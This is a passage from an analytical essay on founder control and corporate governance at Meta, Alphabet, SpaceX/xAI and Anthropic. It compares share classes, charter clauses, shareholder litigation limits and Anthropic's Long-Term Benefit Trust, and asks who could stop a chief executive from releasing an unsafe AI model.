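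In 2026, Meta's board made a similar case against equal voting. It said the company's share structure lets directors and managers "focus on the long term", and that various studies had found no harm to performance. It also argued that its independent directors look after shareholders' interests, and that the lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, is "an appropriate counterbalance" to Zuckerberg. In a leaked recording from 2019, Zuckerberg told employees that without voting control, "there were several points where I would've been fired".

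The claim about long-term focus has some support. In 2006 Zuckerberg turned down Yahoo's offer of about $1 billion for Facebook, although many of the people around him wanted to sell, and Meta was worth about $1.5 trillion in 2026. But his control also let him keep funding the metaverse for years after large investors had lost faith in it. Nvidia has grown larger than either Meta or Alphabet with one vote per share, so founders do not need extra votes to build for the long term. Two companies are too few to show how dual-class shares affect performance, but researchers have studied the question across many dual-class companies.

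Two votes on how often shareholders should vote on executive pay cast doubt on the Meta board's claim to look after all shareholders. In 2025 about 93% of Class A votes favoured an annual advisory vote, but Zuckerberg's votes produced a majority for one every three years. When a shareholder proposed annual votes in 2026, the board opposed the proposal partly because "shareholders approved" the three-year interval. The proposal failed, although it won 87% of the votes other than Zuckerberg's.

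Google's promise to put the world's interests ahead of short-term profit is the part of the defence of founder control most relevant to dangerous conduct. The founders have sometimes kept it. In 2010 Google stopped censoring its search results in China, a decision Brin had pressed for, and gave up most of its search business there. But shareholders cannot hold the founders to the promise. In 2018, after employees protested, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, and in February 2025 it dropped the pledge. Page and Brin held a majority of the votes both times.

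## SpaceX: a chief executive only he can remove

SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, chief technical officer and chair, without his consent. Meta's directors, by contrast, could lawfully dismiss Mark Zuckerberg, although he could then replace them and take the job back. SpaceX builds rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet service. In February 2026 it bought xAI, which develops the Grok AI models, and in June it sold shares to the public.

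### How Musk gets more than four-fifths of the votes

SpaceX has three classes of common stock. Class A shares, the kind it sold to the public, carry one vote each. Class B shares, which belong to Musk and a few others, carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. Nobody held any Class C shares at the time of the listing, but SpaceX could use them, much as Alphabet uses its own non-voting shares, to pay staff or buy companies without diluting Musk's voting power.

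The share counts in SpaceX's draft prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), show how the votes were divided before the offering.

| | All shares (billions) | All votes (billions) | Musk's shares (billions) | Musk's votes (billions) | Musk's fraction of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 6.93 | 6.93 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 12.3% |
| Class B | 5.95 | 59.53 | 5.57 | 55.69 | 93.6% |
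| Total | 12.89 | 66.46 | 6.42 | 56.54 | 85.1% |

Class B carried about 90% of all the votes, so Musk's small fraction of Class A hardly mattered.

The offering added only Class A shares. According to the prospectus, it would leave Musk with 82.4% of the votes, or 82.3% if the banks running the sale used their option to buy more shares, which they did. Most of the drop from 85.1% comes from counting differently. The lower figures leave out 350 million Class B shares that Musk can buy under options, and they use a slightly older share count. Including those options, he would have about 84%. The Council of Institutional Investors wrote that his voting power would rise to 88.4%, but selling one-vote shares to other people could only reduce it.

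Musk also owns nearly half of the company. Excluding the options, he held about 46% of the shares after the offering, and Barchart's *Elon Musk Owns Nearly Half of SpaceX* put his economic stake at 48.4% in August. These figures include 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares that he has not yet earned but can already vote as he likes. Tesla, by contrast, votes his unearned Tesla shares in proportion to other shareholders' votes.

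Musk would therefore be hard to remove even with one vote per share. With 46% of the votes, he would lose a removal vote only if more than nine-tenths of the other votes went against him. The extra votes matter most if opposition is almost unanimous, or if he later sells much of his stake.

### What each protection would stop

The ten-to-one ratio lets Musk win ordinary shareholder votes, and new share issues are unlikely to change that. Even if SpaceX issued every Class A share its charter allows, about 36 billion, and Musk bought none of them, he would still have more than 55% of the votes. He could also sell about three-quarters of his Class B shares before losing his overall majority, if he kept his Class A shares and the other Class B holders kept theirs.

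After that, the right of Class B holders to elect 51% of the directors would protect him. SpaceX's charter, the *Restated Certificate of Formation of Space Exploration Technologies Corp*, rounds the number up, so Class B holders choose five directors on a board of nine and six on a board of ten. Only they can remove those directors. This right lasts as long as any Class B share exists, however few votes the class has overall.

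Musk would need only a majority of the Class B shares to choose most of the board. Other people held about 384 million Class B shares in May 2026, and any that Musk sells to outsiders become Class A shares. He could therefore sell more than 90% of his Class B shares and still keep that power. In the extreme case, he would own about 3% of the company. A founder who relied on ten-vote shares alone would need to own about 9% to keep a majority of the votes.

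A separate clause of the charter makes Musk chair and chief executive for as long as he is willing to serve. Removing him from either job, or from the board, requires a majority vote of Class B shares in addition to any required board approval. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* points out that boards of dual-class companies typically keep the formal authority to dismiss a founder.

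A board's authority to dismiss a chief executive can matter even if the founder can reverse the decision. If Meta's board dismissed Zuckerberg, an interim chief executive could halt a release or preserve records until he returned. SpaceX's clause prevents even a short interruption of Musk's tenure as chief executive. The clause does not cover his post as chief technical officer, so the directors could remove him from that post, but he could then replace most of them.

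Class B shares generally convert to Class A when their owner sells them or gives them away. This stops hostile bidders and Musk's opponents from buying ten-vote shares from existing holders. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk and to the relatives, trusts and other entities that the charter allows to receive his Class B shares.

Class B shares keep their ten votes each if they pass to a spouse, former spouse, parent, grandparent, descendant or sibling, or to a sibling's descendants. They also keep them if they pass to certain trusts, companies and non-profits connected with the holder or the holder's family. Musk's heirs could therefore control SpaceX after his death. The clause protecting his jobs applies only to him, so the board could dismiss an heir who became chief executive. However, the heirs would choose most of the board.

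None of these rights has a sunset clause. Other shareholders cannot add one without Musk's agreement, because Class B holders must approve any change to their rights or to the clause that protects him.

### Limits on lawsuits and proposals

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024. Texas law imposes some limits on shareholders automatically and lets companies adopt others. SpaceX sets further limits in its *Amended and Restated Bylaws of Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026).

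| Limit | What Texas law does | What SpaceX chose |
|---|---|---|
| Directors and officers get a strong presumption that they acted properly | Applies it to every listed company | Opted in as well, though it had no need to |
| Only holders of 3% of the shares can bring a derivative suit | Allows a threshold of up to 3% | The maximum |
| Shareholders must meet ownership and campaigning rules to make a proposal | Lets listed companies opt in | Opted in from the day it listed |
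| Shareholders must sue in the Texas Business Court | Gives this state court power over such disputes | Made it the only court, unless the company agrees otherwise |
| No class actions or juries, and arbitration for some disputes | Does not require any of these | Adopted all three |

A 3% stake, the minimum needed to bring a derivative suit, was worth about $53 billion at the offering price of $135 a share. The ownership table in the prospectus covers directors, senior executives and anyone with more than 5% of a voting class. Of the holders listed, only Musk and a group of investment funds run by Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director, have more than 3%. Smaller investors can sue if they organise and combine their shares to reach 3%. Tesla adopted the same threshold in May 2025 (Tesla, 2025). SpaceX told investors that a federal court had upheld a similar rule at another Texas company, but that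 further challenges were possible.

Shareholders who reach 3% must then overcome the presumption that directors and officers acted in good faith, on an informed basis and within the law. They must prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. A chief executive who carelessly releases a dangerous but lawful AI model has probably done none of these.

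The prospectus gives two versions of the minimum stake an investor needs to submit a shareholder proposal. The risk section puts it at 3% of the voting shares, the figure the Council of Institutional Investors repeated. The description of the Texas statute puts it at either $1 million of shares or 3%. The final bylaws adopt the statute without naming a figure, so an investor with $1 million of shares may well qualify. The investor must also have held the shares for six months and keep them through the meeting.

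The investor must also ask holders of at least 67% of the voting power for their support. At SpaceX, shareholders other than Musk together have less than 18% of the votes, so the investor cannot reach 67% without asking Musk, and asking him alone is enough. The rule does not apply to nominations for director, but Musk can outvote everyone else in those elections.

The ban on class actions affects small investors most. In a class action, thousands of people with modest losses can share the same lawyers. At SpaceX each investor must sue alone, and most would not do so over a few thousand dollars.

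If a court makes a final ruling that the Business Court cannot hear a case, the case goes to arbitration in Houston, where private arbitrators decide it instead of a judge. This matters most for claims of securities fraud, because under federal law only federal courts can hear most of them. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* argues that the bylaws are meant to send those claims to arbitration while looking like an ordinary choice of court. SpaceX maintains that the Business Court can hear them, but concedes that this position is untested. If more than three investors bring claims to arbitration over the same conduct, the others must wait until the first claim ends.

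### If everyone else wanted Musk out

Suppose Musk orders xAI to release a model that SpaceX has tested and found unsafe, and every independent director and public shareholder wants him removed.

The directors could vote to dismiss Musk, but the dismissal would take effect only if a majority of Class B agreed. He holds more than nine-tenths of that class, so he could block the dismissal even if every other Class B holder supported it.

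The directors could leave Musk in his job and order the company to stop the release, or give a committee control over AI products. The charter does not clearly forbid this. But independent directors might not hold a majority of the board, because SpaceX is a controlled company and is not required to have one. Even if they did, Musk could remove the directors elected by Class B by signing a written consent, without a meeting or notice. He could remove the rest in the same way because he has a majority of all the votes. A new board could then allow the release. Before they were removed, the old directors might do best to tell regulators and the public what they knew.

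The public shareholders could not remove Musk either. Together with the other opponents, they would have about 54% of the shares but less than 18% of the votes. With one vote per share and no special clause, they could remove him from the board and elect directors willing to dismiss him as chief executive. Under the current rules, they might not even be able to call a meeting, because only Musk, the board or holders of half of the shares entitled to vote can do so. If that threshold is measured in shares rather than votes, more than nine-tenths of the other shareholders would have to join the request, and Musk would still win the vote.

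Changing the rules would not work either, because Musk could defeat any amendment to the bylaws and Class B holders have a separate veto over changes to their rights. A bidder could offer a high price for the company, but a merger also needs the approval of Class B holders.

Shareholders have a slightly better chance in court. If all the public shareholders agreed, they could easily assemble the 3% of shares needed to bring a derivative suit. They might succeed if Musk had knowingly broken the law, but probably not if the release was merely reckless. Even a successful suit would normally win money for SpaceX rather than remove him. If he had lied to investors about the model's safety, they could sue individually for fraud, but also mainly for money.

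The shareholders could still sell their shares. This would cost Musk money, since he owns almost half of the company, but he would keep his job and the model would still be available.

### The pension funds' objections

Relying on press reports, CalPERS, California's largest public pension fund, and two New York public pension officials wrote to SpaceX to object to its plans before the company had published them. Fortune (2026) found that every provision they criticised appeared in the prospectus that SpaceX filed on 20 May.

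The Council of Institutional Investors' letter followed on 9 June. Its signatories included the comptrollers of New York State and New York City, the treasurers of Illinois, Washington, Connecticut and Oregon, and officials from pension funds in California, Colorado and Maryland. The letter accepted that founder-led companies can create substantial value, but warned that investors would provide the money and have almost no way to hold Musk to account.

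The signatories asked for one vote per share or, failing that, a sunset clause that would end the extra votes within seven years unless each class voted to keep them. They wanted at least two-thirds of the directors to be independent, and either an independent chair or a lead independent director with real powers. They also asked SpaceX to drop the limits on lawsuits and proposals.

The signatories also raised objections about conflicts of interest and investors' right to sue over the offering. SpaceX's charter lets Musk compete with the company and take many business opportunities elsewhere, and SpaceX has joint projects with Tesla. The signatories wanted independent directors to review such dealings. SpaceX said its audit committee would review deals with insiders, although its policy approves some in advance.

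The other objection was to when early shareholders could sell. US law gives investors a powerful claim if a prospectus is misleading, but only if they can show their shares came from that offering. Most companies stop early investors from selling for 180 days, which keeps older shares out of the market. SpaceX let many of them sell sooner, starting just after its first quarterly results. Once the old and new shares mixed, later buyers would find it almost impossible to prove which kind they had bought.

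SpaceX kept the main provisions in its charter and bylaws dated 15 June, six days after the letter: the ten-vote shares, the 51% right, the clause protecting Musk's jobs and the limits on lawsuits. SpaceX and Musk did not respond when Reuters asked about his protection from removal, according to the Miami Herald. In the prospectus, SpaceX defends the takeover barriers as a way to discourage inadequate bids and make bidders negotiate with the board, and the rules on lawsuits as a way to apply Texas law more consistently. Neither argument explains why the board should be unable to dismiss its chief executive.

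Investors still bought 638.9 million shares, and SpaceX raised about $85.7 billion, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The pension funds had little bargaining power because SpaceX did not need their money. Many investors were willing to accept Musk's control at $135 a share. Some may have wanted his leadership, and others may have disliked the terms but expected to make money.

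### Pressures that remain

Most of the limits on lawsuits apply only to shareholders, so neighbours, customers and people harmed by an AI product could restrain xAI more than its public investors can. SpaceX discloses in its prospectus that people have used AI systems to spread illegal and harmful content, and that it has faced investigations and lawsuits over the output of its own AI. It also describes actual and threatened lawsuits over the gas turbines that power its data centres in Southaven, Mississippi, which the challengers say it ran without the required permits. SpaceX says that it has since obtained the permits, but warns that a court could still stop it from using the turbines, which would hurt its AI business.

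Regulators have the strongest means of removing Musk himself. The SEC could ask a federal court to bar him from running any listed company, as it did in 2018, and SpaceX's charter could not override such an order. But the SEC would need evidence that he had broken securities law, and an unsafe AI release might not break it. Other agencies could act against the business, since SpaceX needs licences for its satellites and must obey export controls.

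The US government is also an important customer. It can cancel contracts at its convenience, and some of its work requires SpaceX and its staff to hold security clearances. Officials could threaten to withdraw the contracts or the clearances, though they would hesitate if they had no other supplier for a launch or a satellite service. Private customers have some influence too. Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, rents computing power from SpaceX and could switch to another supplier when its agreements allow.

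Lenders have less influence for now because the offering left SpaceX with far more cash than its long-term debt, which was about $29 billion in March 2026, including a $20 billion bridge loan. But in the second quarter SpaceX spent $18.4 billion on capital investments and lost $541 million on revenue of $7.8 billion, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). At that rate, the roughly $100 billion it had after the offering would cover little more than five quarters of investment, ignoring any cash from its operations. If SpaceX then needs to borrow or sell more shares, lenders and new investors could demand conditions that its existing shareholders cannot impose.

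After those results, the shares fell by as much as 11%, mainly because of the spending on AI, and traded below the $135 offering price, as The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reported. A low share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares. But investors who object to the spending might still welcome an unsafe product if it was profitable.

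Employees could refuse to work on a release or leave for another AI developer. None of SpaceX's key employees has a fixed-term contract, and the company says it competes intensely for AI researchers. If xAI's researchers threatened to leave together over an unsafe release, as OpenAI's staff did over Altman's dismissal, Musk would have to decide whether he could replace them in time.

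## Anthropic: a founders' voting share and a trust that picks most directors

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six other founders together control a majority of the general shareholder vote, as Elon Musk does alone at SpaceX. But that majority lets them elect only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. Under Delaware's default rules, those four could dismiss Amodei, and the founders could not vote them off the board.

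### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its draft prospectus, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
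| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, are among the holders of Class N shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If they sell these shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A shares, which carry votes. Employees lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a competitor, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

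Class F and Class T matter most for removing a chief executive. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding their voting powers together, because they apply to different votes. Class F votes decide general shareholder matters and the election of three directors. Class T carries no vote on those, but it carries the sole right to choose the other four directors.

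Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a controlled company and need not have a fully independent nominating committee. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. She also chairs the board.

### How the founders' share works

The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not a member, though the company says it is still fair to call him a co-founder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

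A majority of the seven founders decides how the LLC votes, according to another Reuters report, Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Dario Amodei therefore has one vote in seven, whereas Musk and Mark Zuckerberg each personally hold a majority of the votes at their companies. Four founders could take away Amodei's board seat, so even with his sister's support, he needs two more founders to be sure of keeping it.

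Unlike ordinary super-voting shares, Class F carries a fixed fraction of the vote, so new shares cannot dilute it. If all the Class A shares together have *A* votes, the Class F share has

(0.501 / 0.499) × *A*

which is about 1.004 votes for each Class A vote. With 12 billion Class A shares, it would have about 12.05 billion votes. If Anthropic then issued another 3 billion, it would have about 15.06 billion, and its fraction would still be 50.1%. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, concludes that no one will be able to outvote the seven founders.

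The founders' own Class A votes are in addition to the 50.1%. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund. This implies about 17 billion shares in total, of which the seven founders would own about 10%. If every share outside the fund were Class A, the founders would have about 55% of the general vote. If partners such as Amazon and Google held another quarter of the company in Class N, they would have about 57%. Each founder can vote these shares separately, so one who disagrees with the LLC's decision can still vote against it.

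If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share splits its votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose the founders deadlock over re-electing Amodei to the board, and 60% of the Class A votes go against him. The Class F votes would also split 60 to 40 against him, and he would lose. In effect, a deadlock turns Anthropic into a company with one vote per Class A share. Deadlocks should be rare, since seven founders who all vote yes or no always produce a majority, but they are more likely if a founder abstains or leaves.

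Founders lose their place in the LLC if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for "cause". Lichtenberg says they can give away 98% of their shares and still keep their place. A founder who did so would have about 5 million shares left, or 0.03% of the company. The founders have pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity, which would hardly affect their control. Rijo found that two charities have given Dario Amodei irrevocable authority to vote their shares, so some donated shares may stay under a founder's influence.

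The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to Reuters, the founders' successors count towards the three. This sunset clause has no fixed date, so the founders could keep their majority for decades. The pension funds that wrote to SpaceX in June 2026 had asked for a seven-year limit.

When Class F ends, Anthropic's directors will be split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Class A holders would then control the general vote, but they could replace only some of the directors each year, and the trust would still elect the majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

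### The Palantir precedent

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes until 2026. That August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was planning to give its founders extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholders. A later Information article, *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, reported that the plan was modeled on Palantir's and covered seven co-founders.

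Palantir, a data analysis company that works for the US military and intelligence agencies, listed in 2020. Its founders, Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and Stephen Cohen, control a special class of shares, Class F, which carries a variable number of votes. These votes bring the founders' total up to 49.999999% of all votes, although certain shares that the founders set aside can take them above that. The three decide by majority how to vote the Class F shares. They keep this power as long as they hold about 100 million shares between them, which was around 5% of the company when it listed.

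| | Palantir | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Founders in the voting group | Three | Seven |
| What Class F provides | Enough votes to bring the founders to 49.999999% | 50.1% by itself |
| Founders' other shares | Mostly count towards the total | Come on top |
| Directors that Class F helps elect | All | Three of seven |

Anthropic's arrangement gives its founders a larger share of the vote than Palantir's does, and lets them keep it with a much smaller economic stake. But Palantir's founders can use their votes to replace the whole board, including any directors who dismiss Karp, the chief executive. Anthropic's founders cannot do this because they control only three seats.

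### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its first investment documents in 2021. It spent the next two years revising the legal structure and looking for trustees, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. In 2023 it amended its charter to create the Class T stock. The trust was to elect more directors as time passed and the company raised more money, reaching a majority of the board within four years.

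The trust is a purpose trust, which serves a purpose rather than named beneficiaries. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances its stockholders' interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under the terms described in 2023, the company and groups of stockholders with large, long-held stakes could go to court to enforce the trust, but members of the public could not.

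Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, which Anthropic says they do in consultation with the company. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, is the only original trustee who remains. Paul Christiano, another original trustee, is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist.

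The fifth seat became vacant in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees who hope for a job at Anthropic have a reason not to antagonise its chief executive, and a ban on owning shares does not remove that reason. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar favoured the company while he was a trustee.

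Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for such decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Mowshowitz worries instead that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The current membership supports his view. Christiano had spent years working on how to control advanced AI, but none of the four present trustees is known mainly for such work.

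The trust can remove only the directors it elects. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists three as of early October: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps resigned. For at least four months, the trust had the right to choose a majority of the board but had chosen only half of the serving directors.

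The trust can also learn of some major decisions in advance. An earlier version of the charter required Anthropic to give the trust five days' notice before a sale of shares with half or more of the votes, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The version that loops read also required notice before the company transferred a sufficiently capable model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, described the trust as able to block important decisions. A right to notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives the trustees time to persuade their directors to object, or to replace them.

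### Who can overrule the trust

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) set out three ways to amend the original arrangement. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow over time, as the company learned how well the trust worked and developed more powerful technology.

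Critics focused on the third way. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The company had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders could not check how large a majority stockholders would need. The charter in force in October 2026 was more protective of the trust. According to loops, it barred anyone from converting the Class T share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent, so any power to overrule the trustees had to be in the unpublished agreement. Anthropic filed that agreement with its prospectus on 26 October.

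Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if they have the employees' support. Employees would presumably give that support through their Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. If he is right, the listing turned an override that protected investors from the trustees in 2023 into one that mainly protects the founders, because investors could hardly assemble a supermajority against a group with more than half of the general vote.

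The need for employees' support is a stronger safeguard than it may seem if many of the staff also think Amodei's conduct dangerous, because they could then prevent the founders from overruling the trust. No other company considered so far gives its employees a formal vote of this kind. However, nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023, and a similarly popular Amodei would probably win the employees' vote.

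### If the trust's directors wanted Amodei out

Suppose Amodei insists on releasing a model that could help people make biological weapons, and the directors chosen by the trust decide to remove him.

To dismiss the chief executive, the trustees would need all four of their seats filled, or their directors would have to win over someone else on the board. Under Delaware's default rules, four of seven directors make a quorum, so four could dismiss him even if everyone else stayed away. If the trustees had only three directors in place, the others could prevent a meeting by not attending, or attend and tie the vote. Anthropic's charter before the listing let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, as he surely would in a vote on his own dismissal. Even if he couldn't break the tie, he would keep his job.

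Anthropic's directors could not surprise Dario Amodei as OpenAI's board surprised Sam Altman. He and his sister would both be entitled to attend a meeting to remove him, and the directors could not act by written consent instead, because that must be unanimous. The founders would therefore have at least a little time to contact employees, investors and the trustees.

If the four directors held firm, Amodei would lose his job as chief executive. He would stay on the board, since only shareholders could remove him and the founders control the shareholder vote. He might also keep his vote in the LLC. Reuters lists removal for "cause" as a ground for losing it, but a disagreement about safety might not be cause in the legal sense.

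The founders could then try to reverse the dismissal, but Class F gives them no power to remove the four directors. At Meta, Zuckerberg could replace a hostile board by signing a document, whereas Anthropic's founders would have to persuade the trustees to choose other directors, or win over one of the four. They could also try to change the bylaws to require more than a bare majority of the board to dismiss a chief executive. Delaware law allows such bylaws, but any protection for the trust's powers in Anthropic's charter would override them. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders' best legal option would be to overrule the trust with the employees' help.

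The founders might not need a legal option. They include the president, the chief compute officer and leading researchers, and they could threaten to resign together. Other AI companies would compete to hire them and anyone who followed. Losing Class E shares would not discourage employees much, since those shares are worth no money. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so a revolt that drove away customers could also cost Anthropic funding it was counting on.

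Anthropic's investors have worried about this for years. According to TIME, they frantically questioned Brian Israel, one of Anthropic's lawyers, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

Anthropic's directors would be better placed than OpenAI's were in one respect. OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, so they could negotiate away their seats as part of the deal that brought Altman back. At Anthropic the trustees fill the four seats, so even if directors resigned under pressure, the trustees could replace them with people who would uphold the dismissal. The pressure would then fall on four or five part-time trustees. They own no shares and would lose no money if the price fell, but they would have to decide whether to risk the collapse of a company whose mission they are supposed to protect.

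### If the trust does nothing or agrees with the founders

The table assumes that all seven seats are filled and that the directors chosen by the trust vote together, as do the other three.

| Directors chosen by the trust | Majority of the founders | Amodei's job as chief executive | Amodei's board seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want him out | Want him out | Loses it | Loses it |
| Want him out | Support him | Loses it, unless the founders reverse the dismissal | Keeps it |
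| Support him or do nothing | Want him out | Keeps it | Loses it |
| Support him or do nothing | Support him | Keeps it | Keeps it |

The prospectus warns that public shareholders, who own Class A shares, will usually be unable to change the result of a shareholder vote. If the founders deadlocked, these shareholders could decide whether Amodei kept his board seat, but they still could not dismiss him as chief executive.

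If the chief executive is reckless, an inactive trust is a greater danger than a hostile one. Trustees can fail to act without announcing anything, for instance by leaving a seat empty. With only six directors, a vote on whether to delay a model, for example, could end in a tie. Amodei would then have the deciding vote if the listed company kept the rule described by loops. Four outsiders with other careers might also learn of a problem too late, because they rely largely on the company for information.

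If the trustees and the founders both support Amodei, shareholders can still sell or sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law lets holders of 2% of such a company's shares, or of $2 million worth if it is listed, sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against other interests. At SpaceX, by comparison, shareholders need a stake of about $53 billion to bring a derivative suit. A suit against Anthropic's directors would be hard to win, because directors satisfy the duty if they make an informed and disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. People outside the company who might be harmed by a dangerous model cannot bring this kind of suit.

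Public shareholders also cannot fill a board seat on their own, as earlier investors could. In 2023 Anthropic created a seat for its newer investors to fill, so that their views would be directly represented. Yasmin Razavi held it in October 2026. Since the listing, Class A and Class F shareholders have voted together to elect the third director outside the trust's control, so the founders decide who it is.

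### The company's reasons and the scholars' objections

In making its case for the trust in 2023, Anthropic argued that AI might create larger risks than any earlier technology for people who have no dealings with the companies building it, and that laws had not caught up. Unlike customers, workers and suppliers, people at risk from a pandemic or a cyberattack cannot bargain with a company or refuse to deal with it. Becoming a public benefit corporation allowed Anthropic's directors to consider the public, but only stockholders could elect or remove them. Anthropic intended the trust to make directors answerable to people with no financial stake in the company.

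That argument supports Class T much better than Class F. The founders' share makes Anthropic's executives less answerable to investors without making them more answerable to anyone else. The prospectus defends the founders' share by saying that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warns that their decisions may conflict with shareholders' financial interests, even in the long term. As evidence that Anthropic puts safety before profit, it cites the restricted release of Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and the decision not to build image and video generators. But Anthropic made both choices before the founders had any extra votes. The choices suggest that the founders are willing to give up revenue, but are much weaker evidence that they need a voting majority to do so.

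A better argument for Class F is that it may protect the trust. Public investors who disliked a costly safety decision could otherwise try to assemble the supermajority needed to abolish the trust, but with Class F in place they would need the founders to join them. However, the same votes make the trust easier to overrule if the threat to safety comes from the founders rather than investors.

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) objects to the trust itself. It calls bodies like the trust and the OpenAI Foundation "self-appointed mission guardians" and finds only one earlier example of guardians who could override investors, at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it left an independent board in charge of the social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank.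 Several US states then sold their Unilever investments. Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling in the settlements, and the independent board sued Unilever.

The paper concludes that the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. It suggests that this risk can explain why Anthropic gave a supermajority of investors a "kill switch" for firing its trustees. But one ice cream company is weak evidence about AI developers, and Unilever could defeat the guardians only because it controlled the assets, whereas Anthropic has no parent company. The more worrying parallel is that guardians can antagonise the people in charge without being able to stop them. Anthropic's trustees could be in that position if the founders and employees united against them.

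Investors might also weaken such structures by placing a lower value on companies that have them. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to modify their agreement. Anthropic went public with both the trust and the founders' voting share in place, at an expected valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which suggests that this pressure may be weaker than he feared. But the company has not yet made a safety decision that costs its public shareholders a great deal.

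### Who decides whether to release a model

The trust is poorly suited to stopping a single model release, because replacing a chief executive takes days at best and a company can release a model in minutes. According to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so it influences the company through the directors it chooses and the advice it gives. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release directly.

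Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's arrangements to leave such decisions to the board. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and another company official decided whether to go ahead with models that needed stronger safeguards. They had to tell the board and the trust first, but did not need the approval of either.

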